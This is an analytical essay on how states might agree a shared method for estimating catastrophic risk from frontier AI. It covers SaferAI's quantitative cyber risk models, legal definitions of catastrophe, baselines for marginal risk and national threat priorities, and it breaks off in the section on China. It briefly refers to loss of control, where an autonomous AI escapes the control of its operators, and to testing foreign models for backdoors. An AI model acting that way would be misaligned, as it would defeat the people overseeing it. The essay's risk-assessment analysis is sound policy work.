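# Agreeing a Common Method for Estimating Catastrophic Risk from Frontier AI across States

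## What would states be agreeing on if they agreed a method?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that developers build on them. A model at the frontier this year may therefore be ordinary the next. EU law also uses a standard that changes with the technology. The European Commission's guide to that law, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), describes "systemic risk" as large-scale harm from the most advanced models at the time, or from others with an equivalent impact.

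The catastrophes at issue are of two kinds. People may misuse a model to make biological or chemical weapons or to mount cyberattacks, or an autonomous system may escape the control of the people who run it (loss of control). Cyber misuse has the longest track record and offers far more history to estimate from than biological attack or loss of control. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work.

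Several governments now call for common standards or agreed thresholds for frontier AI. They could agree on a risk ceiling, which is the maximum level of risk that AI development or use may impose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from civil aviation, the US rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or roughly once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Frontier AI has no equivalent, and most leading companies instead set capability thresholds, which specify the model abilities that trigger extra safeguards. Microsoft's, for instance, refers to "meaningful uplift" to an attacker of low or medium skill. Jackson and colleagues object that such wording is vague, treats risk as a yes/no matter, and often leaves unclear what the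 uplift is measured against.

Replacing vague wording with a numerical ceiling would not ensure that states reach the same decision. Two governments could sign the same ceiling, estimate the same model's risk in good faith, and arrive at figures a hundred times apart. One could then block the model while the other allowed it.

National AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would probably do much of the estimating. One example is the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of these institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), known until December 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives companies' reports on the risks of their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025),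 the Commission can enforce the EU's rules on these models from 2 August 2026.

### From a test result to an estimate of harm

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, set out one of the fullest published methods for estimating risk from evidence. Its six steps are easier to follow with a simplified case from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). In this case, a moderately resourced criminal group attacks small firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The group uses AI to collect email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages.

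**Choosing scenarios.** Assessors describe each possible attack by its actor, target and type. The SaferAI team's categories yield 560 combinations in the cyber domain alone. The team narrowed these down by looking at historical data, plausibility and the ways AI might help, and checked the choices with specialists. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), ended up with nine scenarios.

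**Breaking each scenario into stages.** The team described each scenario with four quantities: how many groups attempt the attack, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to get through every stage, and how much damage a success does. For the stages, the team drew on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. How narrow to make the stages is a matter of judgement. Narrow stages are easier to match to particular tests, and they show where an attack tends to fail. But experts who judge narrow stages may each picture a different attack, and their combined estimates may then not match any attack that could really happen.

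**Estimating the baseline.** The assessors first estimate the same quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using historical rates, incident reports and expert review. As a check, the team sent one reviewer twelve probabilities after secretly altering three of them and the reasoning behind those three. He challenged all three. This result is reassuring, but it comes from only one reviewer, in the domain with the best data.

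**Choosing indicators.** The team then needed evidence about what AI adds, and it chose benchmarks, which are standardized sets of tasks. Its cyber models use two, Cybench and BountyBench. Other evidence is richer, such as uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without AI. But these studies are expensive, and their results apply to one model and soon go out of date. Benchmarks are cheap and work across models, but they are further removed from the real event.

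**Turning scores into probabilities.** A benchmark score doesn't imply a probability of attack, so people have to estimate how the two are related. The assessors rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts: if this were the hardest task that a model could reliably solve (more than nine times in ten), how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop this type of malware? The experts answer for about five levels of difficulty per quantity. Each time, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the domain, so the team also experimented with prompting language models to play the experts.

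**Adding up and stating uncertainty.** A computer draws a value for every quantity from the ranges that the experts gave, works out the resulting harm, and repeats this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation). Within one draw the arithmetic is simple. If an attack has k stages, its chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of passing that stage, given success so far. If there are several independent routes to the same goal, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…, with one bracket per route. Each draw takes all its values from a single expert, so disagreement between experts shows up as a wider spread in the final result. The output is a claim of the form "for a model that scores above X, we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

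Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can compound differences between states' estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has four stages and a 50% chance of passing each. It succeeds about 6% of the time. If each chance rises to 70%, it succeeds 24% of the time, so modest help from AI at every stage can add up to a large increase in risk. Two assessors who put the chance at each stage at 50% and 70% would likewise differ almost fourfold on the attack's chance of success, before counting any disagreement about the number of attackers or the damage.

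The method indicated that the AI systems of late 2025 raised risk above the baseline in seven of the nine cyber scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet, with good reason. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. For the other eight, the team relied on simulated experts, whose estimates one human specialist reviewed. According to the methodology paper, the ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, not the spread of outcomes, so the method probably understates risk where rare events cause most of the damage. The method also assumes that the test results show a model's full ability. If testers failed to draw that out, the estimates for every scenario would be too low.

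### Other methods, other kinds of answer

Jackson and colleagues propose setting thresholds with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable with a probability for each possible state and each arrow shows that one variable influences another. The SaferAI team also uses these networks, but to add up individual attack chains. Jackson and colleagues start from the threshold, break it into elements such as the attacker's skill and the degree of automation, add defences, and estimate how close a model comes to crossing it. New evidence about one node then updates the rest. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, take a technique from nuclear power and aerospace but avoid exact probabilities because, they argue, unprecedented events do not support them. Assessors work through a taxonomy of what an AI system can do, knows and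 has access to. They give each scenario one of six levels of severity and one of nine levels of likelihood, which step down by orders of magnitude, and a fixed table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The summary reports the highest level found, not the average.

Three states could have identical test results, but one might report a distribution of losses in dollars, another a probability of crossing a threshold, and the third a "level 7". It would be hard to tell whether they agreed about the risk.

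### Parts of the chain that states could share

States could agree on only part of the method, such as threat models, evaluation protocols, expert elicitation or the disclosure of assumptions. Each would remove a different reason for their estimates to diverge.

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and where AI contributes. If states shared threat models, they would at least be estimating the same events. The term needs care in a negotiation because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, cybersecurity specialists use "threat modelling" for threats to a system, while people in AI risk management sometimes use it for threats that the system poses to society. In cybersecurity, MITRE ATT&CK provides a common vocabulary of attack steps. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, no equivalent exists for chemical, biological,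 radiological and nuclear weapons or for loss of control. These areas also have the least historical evidence to draw on.

An evaluation protocol is the full set of choices testers make about tasks, prompts, tools, limits and scoring. It covers more than a shared benchmark, because two institutes can run the same tasks but measure different abilities if they allow the model different tools or amounts of time.

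States could standardize expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them, to different degrees. They might adopt the same questions and the same rule for combining answers while each state chooses its own experts. They would go further by using a joint panel, and further still by accepting its estimates.

Disclosing assumptions looks like the least demanding option, since a state can disclose its reasoning without changing it. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record their key assumptions, the quality of the evidence, and how far the result would shift if an assumption failed. Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing even unreliable numbers, because experts can then pinpoint where they disagree. However, some of the detail would help an attacker, so full publication is unlikely to be the norm.

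### Which choices are factual

Established risk management separates estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. In the standard process Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria, analyses likelihood and consequences, and only then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI separates analysis from acceptance in a similar way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows. If this separation were perfect, states could agree on the analysis as a scientific question and leave the maximum acceptable risk to politics.

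The distinction between questions of fact and value judgements holds in part. Whether a model solves a task, how many groups run ransomware campaigns and how often they succeed are questions of fact, even if they are hard to answer. Which harms count, whether to measure deaths and dollars on one scale, and how much risk is tolerable are value judgements. Some choices that look technical involve both. Somebody has to decide which nine of 560 combinations stand for the rest, whether a summary reports the worst scenario or the average one, and how cautious to be when evidence runs out. In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may call for conservative, upper-bound estimates, while a lower bound may be enough for ranking safeguards. Choosing caution means judging that a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, and negotiators may not notice that judgement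 because it is made within the analysis.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have so far agreed on something looser than any of the methods above. Their *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) commits them to building a "shared scientific basis" on six aspects of a good assessment, which should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. The members did not agree on how to carry out an assessment, and all the methods above could plausibly meet most of the six criteria. The members also kept flexibility in how they weigh risks against benefits and in the assessments themselves.

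### How far the field is from a settled method

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) already commit to modelling and estimating each systemic risk. The Code states that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", but it does not define the state of the art for risk modelling, and Jackson and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on it. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and governance, and it is mostly a list of open questions.

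Some of these are fundamental. There is no agreement on which type of model suits which risk, and results are hard to compare when groups model the same scenario with different structures. Most current models treat their quantities as independent, which is rarely justified, because AI capabilities tend to rise together. However, modelling the links takes much more work as quantities are added, because five quantities have ten pairwise links and ten have forty-five.

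Incomplete coverage is a more difficult problem for anyone who wants to set a ceiling on risk. Any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, so many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound above the ceiling would show that a model is too risky, but one below the ceiling is little evidence that the model is within it.

States would also be agreeing on how to validate a risk model. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes in question have not happened, so no comparable records exist. The workshop's participants saw some promise in checking parts of a model, for example by comparing its predictions with uplift studies. That could expose a bad estimate for one stage of an attack, but it would not show that the estimate of total risk is right.

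The participants did nearly agree that the field should expect to use several models rather than a single unified one. Models that disagree about annual damage may still rank safeguards in the same order, and Jackson and colleagues regard such agreement as informative in itself. On this view, a common method would consist mainly of common inputs, rules for running several calculations side by side, and a record of the assumptions that make their results differ. That may be enough to decide which safeguards to fund first, but setting a ceiling also requires knowing the level of risk, which a shared ranking does not provide.

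## What event, unit and baseline would every state have to use?

Suppose several states agree to limit deaths from frontier AI to 100 a year. They would still have to settle the event (which deaths count), the unit (whether the limit applies to each model or to all models together) and the baseline (what they compare a new model with). If they choose differently, two states could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, even if they accept the same test results and probabilities.

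### Which events count as a catastrophe

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, covers the risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

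New York's RAISE Act originally used a different cut-off. It covered "critical harms" to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers then amended the act, and the definition in the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) matches California's almost word for word. Illinois later adopted a definition that the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical".

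Three US states share a written definition but may not apply it in the same way. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that California is still making basic choices about its law, such as how to sort the information it receives about AI incidents.

Other official definitions use a higher threshold or give no number. The UK's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The US emergency agency FEMA gives no figure, referring to "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption". *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) cites both definitions; it was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The European Commission's description of "systemic risk" has no figure either. *Measurement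 challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) reports that Anthropic's 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophic harm.

| Definition | People harmed | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California, Illinois and New York (as amended) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
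| New York (original wording) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| FEMA; EU "systemic risk" | No figure | No figure |

Kasirzadeh objects that Anthropic gave no rigorous justification for its figures, which makes them easy to manipulate. A developer could argue for a higher death-toll threshold to put its model in a lower risk class. Governments with a national developer to protect would be tempted to do the same, and Kasirzadeh warns that differing standards could cause international tension.

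The choice of cut-off can affect an estimate more than disagreement about evidence does. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of an event is inversely proportional to the minimum number of deaths, so that an event with at least 1,000 deaths is a tenth as likely as one with at least 100. An assessor using the British cut-off of 1,000 would then report a probability about one-twentieth as high as an assessor using a cut-off of 50 would. The gap would be wider if the second assessor also counted serious injuries, as California does.

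States would also need a common rule on causation. Anthropic's 2023 definition covered only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". California's wording is looser, requiring only that a model "materially contribute". If a group used a model to solve several laboratory problems while preparing an attack, but would eventually have solved them anyway, California's wording could plausibly cover all the deaths, while Anthropic's 2023 wording would cover none of them.

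The words "in a single incident" also exclude damage that accumulates across separate incidents. A thousand separate ransomware attacks that cost $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage, yet none would be a catastrophe under California's definition. That may be the right choice for a law about catastrophes, but an assessor who adds up all the damage in a year is measuring a different quantity.

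### Expected deaths or the chance of a disaster

Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes and usually stated per year. Exceedance probability is the chance that harm passes a stated size within a stated period. The two measures can rank the same pair of risks in opposite orders. For example, one AI system might contribute to many small incidents and cause about 150 deaths every year, while another has a 1% chance each year of causing a single disaster with 10,000 deaths. The first is worse by expected harm, with about 150 deaths a year compared with 100 for the second. But if the ceiling is on the chance of more than 1,000 deaths in a year, only the second system counts toward it.

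For an agreement about catastrophes, exceedance probability seems closer than expected harm to what governments want to limit. But it doesn't measure how far the harm goes beyond the cut-off, so a 1% chance of more than 1,000 deaths might mean 1,001 deaths or ten million. States could deal with this by setting limits at several sizes, permitting a much lower probability of a million deaths than of a thousand. Expected harm reflects the size of the worst outcomes, but a single remote scenario with an enormous toll can dominate the total, and the evidence about such scenarios is usually the poorest.

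Combining deaths and economic damage in one figure requires putting a price on a life. Kasirzadeh asks what principles should guide that valuation across different regions. If two governments used different prices, the same disaster would count for more in one state's estimate than in the other's. Separate ceilings for deaths and economic damage would avoid the need to price lives.

The states must also decide whose risk they are adding up. A ceiling of 100 expected deaths per model is easy to apply, since each model has one developer and one test report. But it doesn't limit the total, as thirty models could each use their full allowance. A ceiling per developer would discourage a company from splitting its risk among several products, though it would still let the total grow with the number of companies. (The aviation rule of one failure per billion flight hours has the same property, because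 the expected number of accidents rises with traffic.)

A ceiling per country would need a rule for harm that crosses borders. A developer in one state may train a model that a criminal in a second state uses against people in a third, and the rule could assign the deaths to any of the three. A world total avoids this question and matches what people care about, but governments would then have to negotiate how to divide it among themselves.

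Assessors also cannot get the world total by adding up the figures for individual models. Kasirzadeh notes that a family of models could together pass a catastrophic level that none reaches alone, for example if an attacker combines them. The sum can also be too high. If three developers offer equally useful models, an attacker may need only one, and adding the three estimates would count the same attack three times.

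### A formula for added harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into a common unit. For misuse they chose expected harm and built on the SaferAI team's six-step method. Their formula for the harm that AI adds in a year is:

added harm = sum over all paths of [(N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)]

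A path is one kind of attacker carrying out one kind of attack, such as a criminal group using ransomware against large companies. N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a successful attempt. AI can raise any of the three.

For ransomware against large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that AI leads to 10% more attempts and that these extra attempts succeed 60% of the time, which adds $12 billion. The success rate of the original 50,000 attempts stays at 50%. If those attackers also used AI and their success rate rose to 60%, the same formula would give a total increase of $32 billion. Two states could therefore use the same formula and still get estimates for this path that differ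 almost threefold, because they made different assumptions about who uses the model.

The total across all ten cyber paths depends heavily on the starting figure for global cybercrime damage. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It is based on security spending and on surveys of British businesses and American individuals, scaled up to the world. The FBI received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound because many victims never report. The $500 billion estimate is an imperfect baseline for a world without AI because it dates from early 2026 and may well include crimes in which attackers already used AI.

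On the $500 billion baseline, a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if the public could use it through the developer's servers. The result is proportional to the baseline, so starting with the FBI's figure would give about $2.3 billion. If the ceiling were $10 billion, a state using the first baseline would reject the model and a state using the second would accept it, solely because their baselines differed.

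The estimate depends little on how good the model is. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six out of ten attempts, which is the source of the 60% success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two out of ten, which gives an estimate of $55.9 billion. The estimate for a model that never completed the attack would still be $49.9 billion, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other simple crime that the test doesn't cover. The 60% is also doubtful as a success rate against real companies. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied success rates for the separate stages of an attack, they got 8.4%, about a seventh as much, and they do not resolve the discrepancy.

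They acknowledge that most of the inputs, apart from the global damage figure and the test results, are their own assumptions, and they describe the results as illustrative. They defend a narrower conclusion, that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of harm a year at every baseline from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose $1 billion because of SB 53, but they stress that the comparison is loose, since their figure is a yearly total and the law's is for a single incident. Most of their total consists of small crimes that fall far short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

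The estimate also leaves out the model's possible benefits. Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws, and Anterola and colleagues think defenders are best placed to do this against the common crimes that make up most of the total. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from those crimes, the estimate would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. A common method would have to specify whether the ceiling applies before or after subtracting the harm that defensive AI prevents.

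### The same model under different release conditions

Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and 2 for open weights, which let anyone download the model and remove its safeguards. For access limited to vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who would rarely pass identity checks, to 0.09 for state-backed groups, which can pose as legitimate customers.

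| Release | Factor | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The estimate for one model thus varies more than 400-fold between open weights and vetted access, but the factors behind this range are among the least certain numbers in the paper. Anterola and colleagues cite no measurements for them and want auditors to replace them with evidence, such as data on how often criminals pass identity checks or get around a model's refusals. On their central estimate, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the added harm below $1 billion, and nobody has shown that any company's safeguards do this.

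States could agree to estimate risk before safeguards, after them, or both. The estimate before safeguards depends on fewer unmeasured quantities and shows how much damage a stolen model could do. The estimate after safeguards is closer to the risk people would face, but an assessor who accepts a developer's claims about its safeguards can get almost any answer. Reporting both would at least show how much a low estimate depends on the safeguards.

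Because the dollar figures are so uncertain, Anterola and colleagues do not use them to set their proposed minimum standard for cyber risk. Their lowest trigger for extra safeguards is met if a model completes the full simulated attack even once, with the computing budget and test setup fixed in advance. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have met it. States could adopt such a trigger without agreeing on a baseline, but they could not use it to estimate how much harm to expect, so it can't replace a ceiling on risk.

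### Why biology has no number

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues kept the formula and chose casualties as the unit, but went no further. All three terms in the formula have some connection to recorded events in cybercrime, but none do in biology. The rate of successful sophisticated attacks in modern times is effectively zero, no one has observed how often an attacker gets through every stage, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. The estimates therefore have to rely on expert judgement, which can't be checked against records.

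The available tests don't fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the pathogen, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. AI models already do very well on questions about planning. There is far less evidence about the stages that require materials, equipment and practical skill, which are still the main obstacles. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers all six stages, still leaves room for models to score higher, and is one that several groups have checked. The closest thing to a baseline comes from a 2024 exercise at RAND, a US research organisation, in which some teams planned attacks with language models and others had only the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. But RAND scored whole plans, so the exercise gives no probabilities for the separate stages,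 and the models are now old.

Anterola and colleagues sketch a possible future trigger. It could apply when AI at least doubles an attacker's chance of success, on a cautious reading of the experts' estimates, and the gain comes from the stages that now hold attackers back. A ratio is easier to agree on than an absolute number because assessors do not have to know how often attacks occur. For the same reason, a ratio cannot show whether a model is under a ceiling. If there were ten attempts a year and each success killed 10,000 people, doubling a one-in-a-million chance of success would add one expected death every ten years, while doubling a 1% chance would add 1,000 expected deaths a year.

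Differing definitions of the event also cause problems here. The companies' thresholds concern mass-casualty attacks, and Anterola and colleagues designed their biological trigger to match. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a model could fall short of the trigger and still pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

### Added risk compared with what?

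Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond a stated baseline, but developers have chosen several different baselines.

One option is to compare the model with a world without advanced AI, usually by fixing a date. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares what a novice could do with a model to what the same person could do with the tools of 2021. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). A fixed date prevents the comparison from becoming easier to pass each year as other AI models improve. But the baseline becomes less realistic over time because real attackers have newer tools. Testers in 2026 may also struggle to give a control group realistic internet access without including AI-written search results.

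Another option is to compare the model with everything already available, including other AI models. In mid-2025, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all did some version of this. Meta, for example, asked whether a model made "net new" outcomes possible, meaning ones people couldn't achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. This comparison makes sense because withholding a model does little good if an attacker can download an equivalent one.

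OpenAI and Anthropic used a fixed date to judge a model's abilities, but allowed competitors' behaviour to affect the safeguards they would apply. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another company had released a similarly capable model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI announced the change, confirmed that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's framework had a similar clause, and Google wrote that its adoption of certain measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

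The companies have since changed some of this wording. Anthropic's April 2026 policy calls for an argument that there is "no significant increase" in the likelihood that individuals or small teams will cause catastrophic harm. This is as vague as Microsoft's "meaningful uplift", and it specifies no baseline. The companies' cyber thresholds also differ on the baseline. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold compared the harm with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's described what a model could do, without any comparison. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

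*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against practice in other high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let all the companies' standards weaken, as each points to the others.

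California's SB 53 sets an implicit baseline by excluding risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that information was already available. This is closer to a no-AI baseline than to the one used by companies that compare their models with existing ones. The baseline can still move, because the definition doesn't address chatbot answers that people have posted on ordinary websites.

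### One ceiling under three baselines

An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that terrorist groups make ten attempts a year to release a dangerous pathogen, and each success kills 10,000 people. AI changes only the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is 0.1% without AI, 0.28% with the models already available, and 0.3% with a new model.

| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected deaths a year |
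|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 |
| Existing models | 0.28% | 10 × 0.0028 × 10,000 = 280 |
| New model | 0.3% | 10 × 0.003 × 10,000 = 300 |

Whether the new model meets a ceiling of 100 expected deaths a year depends on which deaths count. The model exceeds the ceiling if all deaths from such attacks count (300), or if only deaths above the no-AI baseline count (200). It meets the ceiling if only deaths above what existing models already cause count (20). States could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about whether the developer may release the model.

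The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%. In the other 97% of years nobody dies, so a government could wait decades without learning whether the estimate of 300 deaths was right. The chance with existing models was already about 2.8%, so the world would already exceed a 2% ceiling on the yearly chance of a disaster before anyone tested the new model. A limit of one percentage point on the chance each model adds would allow the new model.

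Both baselines are useful. Refusing the new model would save only about 20 lives a year on average, because attackers could still use existing models. A government that blocked it because AI adds 200 deaths a year would be blaming it for 180 deaths that neither blocking it nor improving its safeguards would prevent. To get back under the ceiling, governments would have to act on models already in use, and they cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

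Comparing a new model with existing ones makes its estimated risk depend on the order of release. If nobody had released a model before, the developer of the first one to raise the chance of success to 0.3% would be responsible for an extra 200 deaths a year, while a second developer with an identical model would be responsible for none. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a reckless company could change the baseline for everyone else this way. States would have a similar incentive, since letting their own developers release early would make later models look safer.

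Small increases in risk then add up. Suppose the new model goes on sale and becomes part of the baseline, and nine more follow, each raising the chance of success by another 0.02 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully report that its model adds 20 expected deaths a year, a fifth of the ceiling. After the tenth model, the chance of success is 0.48% and the expected toll is 480 deaths a year, which is 380 above the no-AI baseline. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and the rule does not prevent it. If each model had added just under the ceiling of 100, the ten together would have added almost 1,000 expected deaths a year.

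Anterola and colleagues faced the same problem with the automation of AI research, a threat whose harm they could not estimate at all, so they measured the speed of progress instead. Their proposed trigger is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months, and they calculate that Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times. They insist on measuring the normal rate over a fixed past period. If the period moved forward, steady acceleration would keep raising the normal rate, and a developer might never reach the trigger however fast progress became.

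A fixed baseline would do the same for a ceiling on deaths. The Frontier Model Forum's main objection is that a fixed standard could handicap careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Companies may also be unable to maintain such a standard, it argues, without industry-wide or international standards. An agreement among states would remove much of that objection, at least for developers in the states that signed. States could keep a running total from an agreed date and report what each new model adds to it. They would have to decide what to do when the total approached the ceiling, because the next developer might be refused for adding 20 deaths after earlier ones had been allowed to add 180.

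## Do the United States, China, the EU and the UK fear the same catastrophes?

States could agree on an event, a unit and a baseline and still report different totals, because each would add up the threats on its own list. If an assessor has no threat model for loss of control, they add nothing for it, which has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero. None of the four powers has a single ranked list of AI catastrophes. Their priorities are spread across executive orders, technical frameworks, a code of practice and research agendas, few of which bind developers.

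### The United States: weapons, cyberattacks and foreign models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models for the US government. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it and told it to focus on demonstrable risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as areas where the most powerful systems may create new national security risks, and it gives CAISI a leading part in evaluating them.

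Loss of control is not on that list, though the plan does call for research on controlling and interpreting AI systems, partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. California's SB 53 does cover loss of control. An American assessor could therefore include or omit it, depending on whether they followed the state law or the federal plan.

The plan also treats some foreign models as a danger in themselves. It calls for evaluating adversaries' AI systems for backdoors, other malicious behaviour and foreign influence. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

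Cyberattacks became the leading US concern in 2026. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in the Brookings Institution commentary *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST only a consultative role. CAISI has its own testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it is unclear whether the two arrangements will connect. The government also uses a classified process to decide which models the order covers. A foreign government that wanted to compare estimates might struggle to find out which agency's threat list the United States was using.

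The newest federal document is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It appears to be the text that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also mentions board oversight. The commitment is voluntary, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path toward self-regulation. Agreeing on these ways of supervising companies would not give states a common threat list, because two companies could both pass an audit of their controls while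 guarding against different catastrophes.

The United States handles military use of AI separately. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 promotes AI across the national security agencies and, according to Tanner and colleagues, orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

### China: runaway agents and dependence on foreign technology

China's main statement of AI risks is a framework from TC260, a standards committee under the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the third version was released in September 2026. That version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. It describes innovation as the first priority and also calls for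 work on shared international norms for catastrophic risks.

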